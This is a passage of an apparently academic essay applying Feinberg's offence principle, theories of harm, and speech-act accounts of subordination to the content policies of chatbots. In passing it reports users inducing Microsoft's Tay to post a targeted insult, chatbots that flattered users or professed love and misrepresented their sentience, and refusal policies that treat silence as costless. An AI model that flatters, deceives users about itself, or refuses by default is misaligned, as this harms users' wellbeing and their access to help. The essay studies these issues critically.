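One side is the seriousness of the offence. Its magnitude depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people feel it. Offence is less serious if people could easily have avoided it, and someone who chose the experience has no complaint. Feinberg also discounts reactions that come from unusual sensitivity. His earlier chapter, *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, has a stricter requirement, the standard of universality. The reaction must be one that could be expected from almost anyone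 picked at random from the nation, whatever their sect, race, age or sex.

The other side of the balance is the reasonableness of the conduct. Brubaker lists the factors as the conduct's importance to the person doing it, its value to society, the availability of less offensive alternatives, the nature of the locality, and whether the person acted from spite. Feinberg presumes in favour of liberty and gives opinions special protection. According to Simpson, Feinberg holds that the offensiveness of an opinion never justifies suppressing it, though an offensive manner of expressing it sometimes can.

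### Offence at the bare idea

Some people are offended by things they never witness. Feinberg calls this profound offence, and the MIT OpenCourseWare slides distinguish it from nuisance in three ways. Someone who suffers a nuisance has to perceive the conduct, thinks of himself as its victim, and considers it wrong because it is unpleasant. Someone who is profoundly offended can be distressed by the mere idea of the conduct, need not be its victim, and is distressed because he believes it is wrong. Feinberg's examples include an elderly survivor of a Nazi death camp whose town has to put up with a Nazi parade, and a principled vegetarian pained by the presence of a meat eater in the community.

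Profound offence is very close to what Liu means by offence, which is a judgement that someone has broken a norm. It also spreads much further than a nuisance such as a bad smell, because people can be offended by conduct they only hear about. Feinberg accepts that nuisance law is an inadequate model for profound offence, and argues that anyone who wants to ban unwitnessed conduct faces a dilemma. If their complaint is about their own discomfort, that discomfort is mostly a by-product of their belief that the conduct is wrong. If their complaint is that the conduct is wrong even though it violates nobody's rights, they are relying on legal moralism, the view that the state may enforce morality as such, which Feinberg rejects.

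According to Brubaker, he makes two exceptions. The first is for offence that is personal as well as profound, as when a widow learns that scientists smashed her husband's face in an experiment. The second is for conduct that someone advertises obtrusively, for instance with a neon sign selling tickets to a display of cannibalism. Brubaker objects that the dilemma will persuade only convinced liberals, because someone appalled by the desecration of a corpse may decide that the fault lies with liberalism rather than with the feeling.

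Cohen-Almagor thinks that profound offence can justify restricting speech if it is as severe as physical injury, especially if the speaker intends it and the audience cannot escape. The main example is Skokie, a suburb of Chicago where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived and where American Nazis announced a rally in 1977. Feinberg acknowledged that the residents could not have escaped their feelings by drawing the curtains. Avoidability therefore depends on both whether people can look away and whether doing so would help.

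### The joke and the verse

The following table applies the test to the ethnic joke, whose only reader is the user who requested it, and to the satirical verse, which has readers in two countries.

| Factor | Case 2: the joke | Case 5: the verse |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | None, as the user wanted it | Slight in one country, severe in the other |
| Duration | None | Brief for most readers, longer for those who brood on it |
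| Extent | Nobody | Few readers in one country, many in the other |
| Avoidability | Complete: the user can simply not ask | High on a page that readers must look for, low in a feed or a message |
| Consent | Given in the request | Given by readers who seek out satire, not by others |
| Unusual sensitivity | Does not arise | Common in the second country, so unusual only by the first country's standards |
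| Value | A moment's amusement | Higher, since mocking a religion can express an opinion about it |
| Alternatives | Many other jokes | A different place, a warning, or a gentler manner |
| Motive | No audience to spite | Depends on who published the verse and why |

The joke's value is small, but there is no offence to weigh against it. Feinberg similarly argued that an obscene book on a shelf offends nobody, because those who want to read it will not be offended and the others need not open it. A private chat is similar. Members of the group the joke is about may be offended to learn that models write such jokes, but that is profound offence at the bare idea, which Feinberg does not accept as grounds for a ban.

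The verse is harder to judge because the answer depends on how it reached its readers. Believers who went looking for anti-religious satire have little to complain of. Those who found the verse in their messages have a much stronger complaint, which on Feinberg's view could support limits on where and how someone displays it, but not suppression of the opinion itself. If the student who asked for the verse never shows it to anyone, case 5 is as easy to judge as case 2.

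The joke, conversely, becomes as hard as the verse, or harder, once the user posts it under a stranger's photograph. The words are the same, but the recipient did not ask for them and could not have avoided them. The model cannot control where a user posts text copied from a chat. But when the model itself sends emails or posts messages on a user's behalf, the developer can apply a stricter rule to what it sends than to what it writes for the user alone.

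The demeaning remark in case 3 falls between these situations. It comes in the middle of a useful answer, so the user reads it before they can avoid it. But it takes only a second to read, and Feinberg gave little weight to brief exposure. He compared hearing an unwanted obscenity on the radio to a mosquito bite, since the listener can switch the radio off. Judging the remark by its brevity seems to miss most of what is wrong with it. The test still gives the right result, because the answer would be just as useful without the remark, and even slight offence outweighs conduct with no value. In case 1 the quoted slur does have some value, and a reader who asks about the court case can expect to see it, though spelling it with asterisks would be an easy alternative. The diet plan in case 4 harms without offending, so the test does not count that harm.

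### Harmless words at the wrong moment

If offence is a kind of disruption, text with unobjectionable content should be able to cause it. Veale describes two automated Twitter accounts that caused offence in this way. @StealthMountain searched for people who had written "sneak peak" and sent them the message "I think you mean 'sneak peek'". The correction was accurate and polite, yet its recipients called the program a busybody, a "spelling fascist" and "the grammar police". @EnjoyTheMovie found people who seemed likely to see a well-known film and sent them messages revealing how the plot turned out. Nobody would object to the same sentence in an encyclopaedia or in a conversation among people who had already seen the film.

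Both programs had too small a repertoire to produce a slur or an insult, so a vocabulary filter would have caught nothing. Their designers deliberately caused offence through their choice of moment and recipient, to entertain onlookers with the outsized reactions. The norm-violation account can also explain these reactions if people endorse norms against spoiling films and correcting strangers. But those norms are about interrupting people, which is the wrong that the disruption account already describes.

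Targeting also makes abusive text worse. In 2016 users induced Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post a sexist insult that included the Twitter handle of a woman whom members of the forum 4chan often attacked. Including a handle directs a tweet at a person, even though a language model processes it only as a string of characters. Veale contrasts this with @twoheadlines, an account that spliced news headlines together. People followed it if they liked the results, so its audience had consented, much as the user in case 2 has.

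### Toxicity as a reason to leave

Engineers have used a similar idea to classify text. In 2017, Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google, launched a free service called Perspective API to help websites moderate comments. The service gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The second half of this definition describes an effect on the audience.

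The service soon became important for language models as well as comment sections. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will close the service after 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has become more capable.

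A Perspective score predicts how raters outside the discussion would judge a comment; it does not measure whether anyone left. Conversation AI, the research project that created the models, explained that the toxicity model scored a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make them leave. Hartmann and colleagues add that the raters' instructions did not match the published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. The instructions let raters label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

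The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and an observational study in which toxic Twitter conversations had larger reply trees. They conclude that the same text repels some readers and engages others. This is strong evidence against measuring offence by whether people leave, but it is a weaker objection to Feinberg's account, because a reader who spends an hour replying to an insult has had their attention captured, like the passenger who stays on the bus.

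Perspective is also hard to use for judging chatbots because it receives a short text without the surrounding conversation, the speaker or the recipient. It therefore gives the ethnic joke the same score in a private chat as under a stranger's photograph. It can process only the words, not the disruption that the definition refers to. A more capable model will not help unless developers also give it information about who will receive the text and whether the recipient asked for it.

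### Whose displeasure counts

Feinberg does not require offence to be reasonable. If some conduct intensely offends nearly everyone and has hardly any value, he thinks a prohibition can be reasonable even when the sensibilities it protects are not. His reason is that officials who decided which feelings were reasonable would be taking sides between citizens' ways of life, which he considers dangerous and illiberal. But it seems to follow that a racist's disgust at an interracial couple holding hands counts to some degree in favour of prohibiting it.

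Feinberg can reply that disgust at the couple will hardly ever be enough to justify a ban, because their conduct matters greatly to them and in most places the disgust is not widespread. The standard of universality in his earlier chapter was also partly meant to stop widespread but irrational prejudice from prevailing over innocent conduct. But these replies depend on how common the prejudice is, and the universality standard gives no protection where almost everyone shares it. Simester and von Hirsch similarly argue that Feinberg's test would let the state ban begging if it irritated enough people intensely enough, even if the beggars had no other way to live.

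They address this problem by requiring a wrong as well as a disliked mental state. A man who detests a stranger's bright orange tie has no complaint against the wearer, but someone treated with deliberate contempt does have a complaint, because people have a claim to be treated with dignity. Cohen-Almagor similarly gives no weight to the offence a racist takes, because its origins are morally deficient.

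This is the right correction for a content policy, but it gives up what made the audience-disruption account attractive, because somebody now has to say which conduct is wrong and defend a norm. A company has less reason than a state to avoid doing so, since it cannot imprison anyone and its users can go elsewhere. Perspective's history suggests what may happen if nobody defends a norm. Under instructions that let raters label a comment toxic merely because people would leave, a rater could mark "I am a gay man" as toxic because homophobes would walk out. Jigsaw's early tests found that its model scored that sentence as toxic, although Hartmann and colleagues stress that outsiders cannot trace such errors to their source.

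A related worry is that those who object most loudly will gain a veto. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Brubaker quotes, warned that if distress at the bare knowledge of an act were enough to forbid it, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objects to. Feinberg responds to this in his treatment of profound offence, and his response covers many complaints about chatbots. Someone who is angry that a model wrote a joke for a stranger is not in the position of the bus passenger, who has to witness the offensive act. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense* notes further limits on his principle: the offence must be serious, the sanction must be effective and necessary, and the penalty should be light, on the scale of a parking ticket.

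The extent of offence also differs from the volume of complaints. A thousand complaints may come from a tenth of the people who received an output or from one in a million. A developer can find out which by surveying a sample of recipients. This does not remove the worry entirely, because the intensity of a feeling is easy to exaggerate and hard to check. Requiring near-universal offence would solve this problem but create a worse one, because the standard would protect only the majority's sensibilities. Mockery of a small religion, for example, will never offend almost everyone. Simpson observes that the offended people in the best-known recent conflicts over offence have belonged to religious minorities.

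### Whether rules against offence produce more of it

Simpson accepts that offence can limit people's liberty, but argues that regulating it may still be self-defeating. Simpson first distinguishes raw offence, a person's immediate aversion to an event, from processed offence, which is what remains after the person has interpreted it. In Simpson's example, a woman unexpectedly sees a man's genitals in public. Her first reaction is much the same whether he is a flasher or an athlete whose shorts have split, but only the flasher is likely to leave her seriously troubled and wanting redress.

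Simpson argues that people's interpretations turn raw offence into processed offence, and that social meanings guide those interpretations. This is why some societies take more offence at breaches of deference and others at displays of the body. Law helps to create social meanings, just as restrictions on smoking have made it seem seedy. A law against offensive conduct therefore encourages people to see their feelings of affront as deserving special concern, and to dwell on feelings that might have faded. Simpson calls this the Backfiring Problem, and it can arise even if nobody exaggerates or takes offence on purpose.

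One objection to Simpson's argument is that laws against noise do not seem to have made people more sensitive to noise. Simpson replies that a din or a stench is unpleasant in almost any culture, whereas what offends people varies widely between cultures, so law has more room to influence it. Another objection is that people ought to take more offence at some things. Rules against sexual harassment may have strengthened victims' sense of grievance, and rightly so. Simpson grants this where the conduct is plainly wrong, but points out that people disagree deeply about whether hard-edged religious satire is wrong. In a shorter essay, *Prevent harm, allow offence?*, Simpson adds that such offence depends on the hearer's own convictions and on how the hearer expects others to regard them, so the hearer bears some responsibility for it.

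The weakest part of the argument is its evidence. Simpson offers no data and says that the claims are partly "hostage to empirical fortune". Simpson also concedes that even if regulation nurtures offence, it may deter more than it creates. Feinberg's principle already requires a prohibition to be effective, so someone could accept the argument and still keep the principle.

A content policy lacks the authority of law, but a popular chatbot may repeat the policy's message to a user many times a week. If Simpson is right, the wording of a refusal matters. A model that declines to write the verse because "this could offend people" treats offence in general as a reason for silence, and invites users to regard their own feelings the same way. If the model instead offers to write the verse for the student who asked, but declines to send it to a congregation because they have no choice about receiving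 it, its reason does not require anyone to be more easily offended.

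## Harm as something other than offence

A developer who finds offence too unreliable a reason for refusing a request can appeal to harm instead, which liberal thinkers have long treated as the stronger reason. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the adult's own good. Applying this to speech, he held that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor. But the state may punish someone who shouts the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because the mob, unlike the newspaper's readers, is likely to act on it at once.

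Feinberg's harm principle is less restrictive. He holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably prevent harm to people other than the actor and no equally effective means has fewer drawbacks. There may be other good reasons, which leaves room for his offence principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* gives his definition of harm as a "wrongful setback to (or invasion of) someone's interests". A person's interests are the things they have a stake in, such as health, income, safety and reputation. The word "wrongful" excludes fair losses, like those of a shopkeeper whose customers find a better shop. Judgements of a model's output are clearer if they address first whether someone's interests were set back and then whether anybody wronged them. Below, "harm" means only the setback.

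### Worse off than what?

Deciding whether someone has been set back requires a baseline for comparison. The simplest baseline is how the person was doing before, but it can lead to conclusions that are hard to believe. In case 4, a reader with an eating disorder receives a low-calorie diet plan. Suppose she was recovering and the plan slows her recovery. She is still healthier than she was a month ago, so by this baseline the plan did her no harm.

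A better baseline is how she would have fared without the plan. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes this comparison as the most widely accepted definition of harm, and it correctly counts the slower recovery as harm. But if she would otherwise have found the same plan on a website a minute later, she is no worse off for having asked the model, so this definition counts no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition, under which an event harms someone if it causes a state of affairs that is itself a harm for them. The model's plan caused her relapse, and she would be better off without the relapse, so the plan harmed her even though she would have found it on the website anyway. A developer who argues that the information is freely available elsewhere is therefore relying on the first definition, and someone who accepts the second need not be persuaded.

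The remaining baseline is what the person was owed. If users are owed a warning about strict diets, a user who gets no warning is worse off than she was entitled to be. This baseline fits many ordinary complaints, but it builds a moral judgement into the definition of harm. Nobody can then use the harm to prove that the model's answer was wrong, because identifying the harm requires first deciding what the user was owed.

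*Counterfactual harm* recommends comparing an action with a specific default. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) turns the idea into a formula for decisions by an AI system. Let *Y* be 1 if things go well for the person and 0 if they do not, let *d*₁ be the decision under consideration, and let *d*₀ be the default. The harm of *d*₁ is the expected value of

max(0, *Y* under *d*₀ − *Y* under *d*₁).

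The formula replaces every negative difference with zero before averaging, so benefits to some people cannot cancel harm to others. Suppose 100 people ask for the diet plan and the default is to refuse. Thirty do well only because they received the plan, two do badly only because they received it, and the rest are unaffected. The average effect is a clear benefit, but the harm is 2 in 100.

The choice of default matters just as much. If the default is refusal, refusing can never count as harmful, since it is compared with itself. A content policy that describes refusal as the safe option assumes this default. If the default is instead a careful answer that would have helped the same thirty people, refusing everyone has a harm of 30 in 100. Wang and colleagues' argument against refusing all questions about food makes sense only if the default is an answer of this kind.

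### Harm and offence apart

The diet plan in case 4 damages the reader's health, but neither account of offence covers this, because the plan breaks no norm she endorses and does not capture her attention against her will. The damage is harm in Feinberg's full sense only if someone wronged her, for instance if the developer ignored a risk it could have foreseen.

A stereotype can also do harm without offending anyone. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) defines representational harm as the risk that a model's output will lower a group's standing by shaping what people believe about it. Such output often looks neutral or even kind, and the stereotype may be statistically accurate. Few readers would be offended by a model that always casts women as the patient nurses in its stories. Any harm comes from the repetition, which a rater who sees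 one story at a time will miss.

The verse in case 5 can offend a believer without harming her, because an evening of indignation does not affect her health, income or safety, and the verse does not suggest that believers should have fewer rights. The line between offence and harm is not perfectly sharp, since distress that lasts for weeks and stops someone working does set back their interests. The verse would also do more than offend if her neighbours recited it to drive her children out of a school.

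### Waldron on assurance

Many people feel that abuse of a whole group does something worse than cause brief indignation, even when no one can point to a lost job or an injury. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has given the best-known explanation. *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* (Simpson, 2013) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

1. Every member of a just society is entitled to the same basic standing as everyone else. Waldron calls this standing dignity. It is a social fact about a person, not a feeling of self-worth.
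2. To enjoy that standing, people need assurance that others will respect it. They must be able to go to work or walk down a street without expecting abuse, exclusion or violence.
3. A society gives this assurance mostly without words, through what people ordinarily see and hear in public. That makes it fragile, and members of groups with a history of oppression need it most.
4. Public hate speech undermines it, because it makes visible that some people do not accept the group as equals.
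5. Assurance is part of having equal standing, so whatever undermines the assurance damages dignity itself.

Waldron compares messages such as a poster reading "Muslims Out!" to a slow-acting poison that builds up word by word. If his argument works, the poster harms even Muslims who are not offended by it, and the law has a reason to restrict such messages that does not depend on hurt feelings.

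The third premise makes the argument awkward to apply to a chatbot. A poster damages assurance because everyone can see it and knows that others can too. The ethnic joke in case 2 has one reader, so it can hardly change what a passer-by expects from strangers. The demeaning remark in case 3 is also private, but if a popular model often makes such remarks, people will find out, and members of the group may reasonably wonder what it writes about them to employers or landlords. Waldron's argument gives a developer more reason to worry about remarks a model makes often than about a single reply.

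### Simpson's objections

Simpson agrees that hate speech attacks dignity in one sense, since the speaker denies that the targets are equals, but this denial does not necessarily make them less equal. Simpson imagines a man who constantly berates a mixed-ethnicity couple at work because he thinks the law should still forbid their relationship. His conduct is appalling, but where law and custom support the couple, he is mistaken about their status. Justifying a general restriction requires showing that hate speech lowers its targets' position in society at large.

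Simpson finds two versions of the assurance argument and rejects both. In the first, restricting hate speech would make a society more equal over time. This may be true, but it is a prediction about a complicated system in which institutions and economic conditions also matter, and Waldron has not shown that hate speech is an important cause of inequality rather than a by-product of it. In the second, hate speech immediately takes away people's sense of security. Simpson answers that the real threat is the contempt behind the words. A sheltered woman might not know how many of her neighbours despise her. A hateful poster that made her aware of this would reveal an existing danger, and banning the poster would not remove that danger.

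The second objection seems too strong. The woman needs decent conduct from her neighbours, and not everyone who feels contempt acts on it. A man who despises immigrants but keeps quiet and treats them correctly is little threat to them. If hearing others speak makes him readier to act, the speech has added to the danger and not merely revealed it. Whether speech has this effect is a causal question, so the first objection comes up again.

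### Bousquet's defence

In *Words That Harm*, Bousquet argues that hate speech constitutes harm, because it is itself an act of discrimination, and also causes further harm. Someone who shouts a slur on a bus changes what seems permissible there, and others follow. Bousquet cites research on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign in which people who had read Trump's prejudiced statements were more likely to write offensive things about both the groups Trump had mentioned and other groups. In a related study, prejudiced citizens tended to keep quiet until they saw members of the political elite express prejudice.

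Bousquet also answers the objection that a single speaker has little power to lower anyone's standing. If one restaurant in a city full of them turned away Black customers, it would barely affect the position of Black people there, but nobody thinks this is a reason to permit it. A person's informal standing is partly a matter of how other people treat them, so a group's standing is lower if enough people treat it as inferior. In a 2019 survey that Bousquet quotes, 61% of Asian Americans, 52% of Black Americans and 46% of Latin Americans said they had been the target of slurs or jokes about their race.

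This is a good answer to the example of the lone bigot at work, but the research on Trump supports it only in part, because it suggests that prejudiced people become more outspoken, not that anyone becomes more prejudiced. Bousquet replies that more racist speech lowers the targets' standing even if attitudes stay the same. That reply relies on the claim that the speech is itself discrimination, so it will not persuade a reader who wants evidence of effects. The bus and the campaign rally are also public settings, where bystanders can see what others tolerate. A user alone with a chatbot learns much less about what other people will accept.

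*Hate Speech Law*, by Brown, raises a different difficulty. Waldron says that dignity is not a feeling, but hateful posters damage assurance only through what their targets think and feel. Some people might see the poster, remember that the police and the courts will protect them, and feel as secure as before. Waldron could answer that it is unfair to make them work at feeling secure, and Brown grants that there are burdens on both sides. The harm still depends partly on who sees the poster, which the appeal to dignity was supposed to avoid. One could repair the argument by asking whether the poster gives people good reason to feel less secure, whether or not they do. That would bring assurance close to Bolinger's idea of rational offence.

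### What studies have measured

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. The participants had come across hate speech in the media, mostly online, but were not its direct victims. The results below are in standard deviations so that studies with different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

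| Outcome | Evidence | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to the target group | 8 experiments, 1,803 people | 0.41 higher |
| Trust between groups | 2 experiments, 248 people | 0.31 lower |
| Depressive symptoms | 2 experiments, 187 people | 1.1 higher |
| Depressive symptoms | 5 correlational studies, 1,933 people | 0.27 higher |
| Violent behaviour | 2 correlational studies, 7,602 people | 0.47 higher |
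| Hate crimes in the same area | 2 studies of places | No effect (−0.02) |

The result on attitudes bears most directly on Simpson's first objection, and it weakly favours Waldron. The margin of error runs from almost nothing to 0.82. The experiments' results also varied so much that Madriaza and colleagues calculate a new experiment could plausibly find a large effect in either direction. Researchers clearly described their method of random assignment in only eight of the review's 22 randomised experiments.

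The large effect on depressive symptoms is based on fewer than 200 people, and a rise in symptoms during an experiment is not a depressive illness. The figure for violence cannot show whether exposure to hateful material came before the violence, since violent people may seek out such material. The finding of no effect on local hate crime is also weak evidence, because a post written in one town can influence a reader in another.

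Waldron's fourth premise, that hate speech undermines assurance, has hardly been tested directly. The fall in trust between Muslims and non-Muslims fits the premise, but the same researcher ran both experiments. Three other experiments found no significant change in how much discrimination minorities perceived after seeing hate speech, though the results varied too widely to rule much out.

Exposure may also provoke resistance. In a survey of adolescent players, *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games* found that those who had witnessed more harassment were somewhat more likely to report hate speech and to confront the speaker. They were also more likely to be toxic in return. The correlations were weak, between 0.20 and 0.24. Overall, the research makes it reasonable to believe that hate speech sometimes increases prejudice among bystanders. It does not establish that hate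 speech is a major cause of lasting inequality, so it does not meet Simpson's demand for evidence.

### Harm from chatbots

Recent studies of chatbots mostly concern the user's own mental health. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 95 from users and 90 from people describing someone else. Delusions featured in 102 of the reports, and 83 described a first episode of mental illness. In 21 reports the chatbot had encouraged harm, and 20 of those came from users, possibly because relatives and friends seldom see the conversation.

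These reports show that people have become seriously ill while using chatbots, but not how often this happens or whether the chatbot's words were the cause. A developing delusion may lead someone to talk to a chatbot for hours, and 29 reports mentioned lost sleep, which can also worsen a person's mental state. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has the same problem. It examined conversations supplied by people who said that a chatbot had harmed them. In every participant's logs, the chatbot had professed love or close friendship and had misrepresented its sentience or its abilities. Without logs from people who came to no harm, we can't tell whether these messages are dangerous or just common in chatbot conversations.

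Random assignment can test whether chatbot use causes harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned participants either to talk to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks or to play word games. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, but the chatbot users reported a stronger desire for social contact after one week and after two. Three weeks may be too short for harm to appear, and an average can hide a few people who fare badly, as in the diet plan example.

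The trial also compared chatbots with word games rather than comparing different kinds of reply, so its results offer little guidance on what a content policy should forbid. Some harm may not come from particular replies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being because people spend less time with one another. If that is right, sustained use could do harm even if every message were harmless, and no rule about text would prevent it.

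Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, are more useful here because they concern the manner of the reply. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering replies made people less inclined to act for the good of others and more reliant on the AI. People who enjoy flattery will not complain about it, so a developer who relied on complaints would miss this harm. However, the experiments measured intentions, which do not always lead to action.

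### Wrong without harm

A certain kind of abuse might be wrong even if researchers showed that it had no bad effects. Imagine two extreme bigots who use a slur in private conversation. No member of the group it targets hears them, neither man can become more prejudiced, and neither will act differently afterwards. The slur has harmed nobody, yet most people would say that the men were wrong to use it. The same seems true of a bigot who mutters the slur alone.

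Someone who thinks that only effects matter could reply that such talk keeps the men's prejudice alive. But the men may read enough hateful material every day to sustain it without saying a word. Another reply is that the men are breaking a general rule against slurs, and that this rule has good effects. But a rule that permitted slurs only among confirmed bigots in private might have equally good effects, and it would excuse these men. Judging by effects alone also oddly implies that a mildly prejudiced person does wrong by muttering a slur, because it might make him more prejudiced, while a complete bigot does not.

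A better explanation is that the wrong lies in what the speaker expresses. To express an attitude, as the term is used here, is to display it and endorse it. A patient who tells a therapist "I hate gay people", confessing something she wants to change, displays hatred without endorsing it. Endorsing a morally defective attitude, such as contempt based on a stereotype, is wrong whatever the consequences. Other reasons can outweigh this wrong without cancelling it. For example, a police agent who has infiltrated a racist group may be justified in using its language and still be right to regret it.

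A consequentialist can deny that the two bigots did anything wrong, and no experiment would settle the disagreement. But the distinction affects what a developer can honestly say. In case 2, where only the user reads the ethnic joke, there is little evidence of harm. A developer may still forbid the joke because it does not want its product to express contempt, but it should then give that reason instead of claiming harm it cannot demonstrate. A company that decides what its model may write can endorse a view, whether or not the model can.

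### How much depends on the recipient

Harms differ in how much they depend on who receives the words, and damage to a third party's reputation depends on this least. Bousquet gives the example of a false publication that calls a neighbour a paedophile. The publication harms the neighbour if other people believe it, even if the neighbour never reads it or feels anything. Almost any reader would think worse of a paedophile, so a developer can recognise the danger without knowing who the readers will be.

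Damage to a group's standing depends on how many people absorb a message and how secure the group's position already is, and very little on any one reader's temperament. The harm from bad advice depends much more on the individual, because a diet plan that suits most readers may endanger someone with an eating disorder. That harm depends on the reader's condition and whether she follows the advice, and a doctor could assess the risk without asking how she felt about the answer. If Brown is right, loss of assurance depends on the targets' own sense of security, though others can judge whether they have grounds to feel secure.

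Distress depends on the recipient more than other harms do. *Listen to Me! Target Perceptions of Digital Hate*, a review of research on targets of online abuse, notes that they differ in how severe they perceive the abuse to be and that its consequences differ accordingly. How much a harm depends on the recipient does not show how serious it is, since bad advice can kill and a damaged reputation may recover. A developer can prohibit false accusations against named people by describing the text alone, but a rule against causing distress has to specify whose distress counts.

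## Speech that harms by what it does

A restaurant owner who hangs a "Whites only" sign in the window forbids Black customers to enter. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the philosopher Rae Langton classify this as an illocution, an act performed in using the words. The sign also has the effects of keeping Black customers away and helping racism persist, but knowing that the owner has excluded them doesn't require counting those who turned back.

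When a restaurant owner puts up a "Whites Only" sign, a customer who stays at home out of fear suffers a causal harm, which is an effect of the sign. The exclusion itself is a constitutive harm, because the owner excludes Black people by putting up the sign. It harms even a Black resident who would never have eaten there, because she loses a permission that her white neighbours keep. *Beyond Speech Acts* (McGowan, 2022) defines speech as constituting harm when it enacts a harmful norm, where norms include permissions and obligations.

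The words alone do not do this. If a prankster stuck the same sign on the window overnight, it might frighten people, but the restaurant's rules would not change.

### Langton's argument

In 1993 Langton defended the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography is itself an act of subordinating women, not only a depiction or cause of their subordination. Langton's clearest example, which Harris and McKinney quote, is of a legislator in apartheid South Africa who says, while enacting a law, that Black people are not permitted to vote. Because the legislator is enacting a law, saying this makes it true.

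1. To subordinate a group is to rank its members unfairly as inferior, to legitimate discrimination against them, and to deprive them unjustly of important powers.
2. A speaker can do all of these things in speaking, given authority over the matter.
3. Some people who speak against a group have that authority.
4. Those people therefore subordinate the group in speaking, and not only through the effects of what they say.

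The second premise relies on a familiar feature of official speech. When a tennis umpire calls "fault", the serve counts as a fault, but a passer-by who shouts the same word only expresses an opinion.

The third premise is obviously true of the legislator but much less obviously true of pornography. Harris and McKinney point out that no single actor, director or publisher has authority over a society's sexual norms. The industry as a whole might, but it may be too loosely organised to perform speech acts at all, and most of its members presumably intend only to make money. Langton answers that pornography has authority in practice because it shapes what its consumers accept as normal. With hate speech, it is clear who is speaking, but the speaker's authority is still in question.

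### A stranger on a bus

Suppose a white passenger on a bus shouts at a Black woman that she should go back where she came from, and everyone else looks out of the window. The man holds no office and cannot put her off the bus. He may have frightened and insulted her, but if subordinating someone takes authority, he does not seem to have subordinated her. Philosophers call this the authority problem.

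Ishani Maitra's solution is that a speaker can gain authority by speaking if nobody objects. Similarly, if one of several stranded travellers starts giving out jobs and the others go along with it, she is in charge even though nobody appointed her. Langton's *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (2015) connects this kind of change with accommodation, in which hearers adjust to what a speaker takes for granted. If a colleague mentions that her sister has bought a house, people who had never heard of a sister accept that she has one. Likewise, the man on the bus speaks as if he were entitled to decide who belongs there, and that assumption may stand unless somebody challenges him.

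It is doubtful, though, that the other passengers' silence amounts to assent. McGowan cites research showing that people rarely answer hate speech in public, because they fear for their safety or do not want to waste energy on a hopeless case. A passenger who keeps quiet for these reasons has not accepted anything. Popa-Wyatt and Wyatt (2017) raise a further problem in *Slurs, roles and power*. If the man and the woman are alone, only her silence could give him authority. But she is his equal and free to answer back until he has subordinated her, so her silence cannot explain how he subordinated her.

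Barnes (2019), in *Subordinating Speech and the Construction of Social Hierarchies*, argues that a speaker's authority depends on the wider society, which distributes it unevenly between groups, rather than on formal position or the local setting alone. This fits the bus example better. If the woman had shouted the same words at the man in front of the same silent passengers, it is hard to believe that she would have lowered the standing of white people. Barnes also argues that many speakers can together have an authority that none of them has alone, as when anonymous users attack someone online using a shared vocabulary. The drawback of this account is that nobody can tell from a single message, or even a single conversation, how much authority it carries.

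Solving the authority problem would still leave other problems. McGowan observes that an abusive stranger does not appear to intend to enact a norm, that his target does not take him to be enacting one, and that his words do not state one. The legislator and the umpire enact norms intentionally, are understood to be doing so, and say what the norm is.

### Whether an act needs uptake

Uptake is the hearer's recognition of which speech act the speaker is performing. Austin thought that most illocutions require it. Someone who shouts "Look out!" to a person who cannot hear has tried but failed to warn them.

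Langton and Jennifer Hornsby used this idea to argue that pornography silences women. If it leads a man to expect that "no" is part of a game, he will not recognise a woman's "no" as a refusal. On their view she has then failed to refuse, although she used the right word and meant it. Philosophers who follow Paul Grice hold instead that a speaker performs an illocution by speaking with a certain intention, which she means the hearer to recognise. If he does not recognise it, she has failed to communicate, but she has still performed the act. This seems to describe the woman's case better, since the complaint against the man is that she refused and he went ahead. The silencing may still be just as serious. As Harris and McKinney report, Maitra argues that being able to refuse is of little use to a woman whom others are systematically unable to understand.

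The dispute matters for any attempt to classify speech in advance. If subordination requires uptake, a racist letter subordinates nobody while it is unopened, and whether it ever does depends on a future reader. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers therefore doubt that anyone can cleanly separate an act from its effects.

Who must recognise or accept a speech act for it to take effect probably depends on the act. A bet needs someone to accept it, but a legislature can take the vote from people who never hear about the law. A restaurant's "Whites only" sign is more like the law, because the staff must recognise it as the restaurant's rule but the people it excludes need not have seen it.

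### McGowan's alternative

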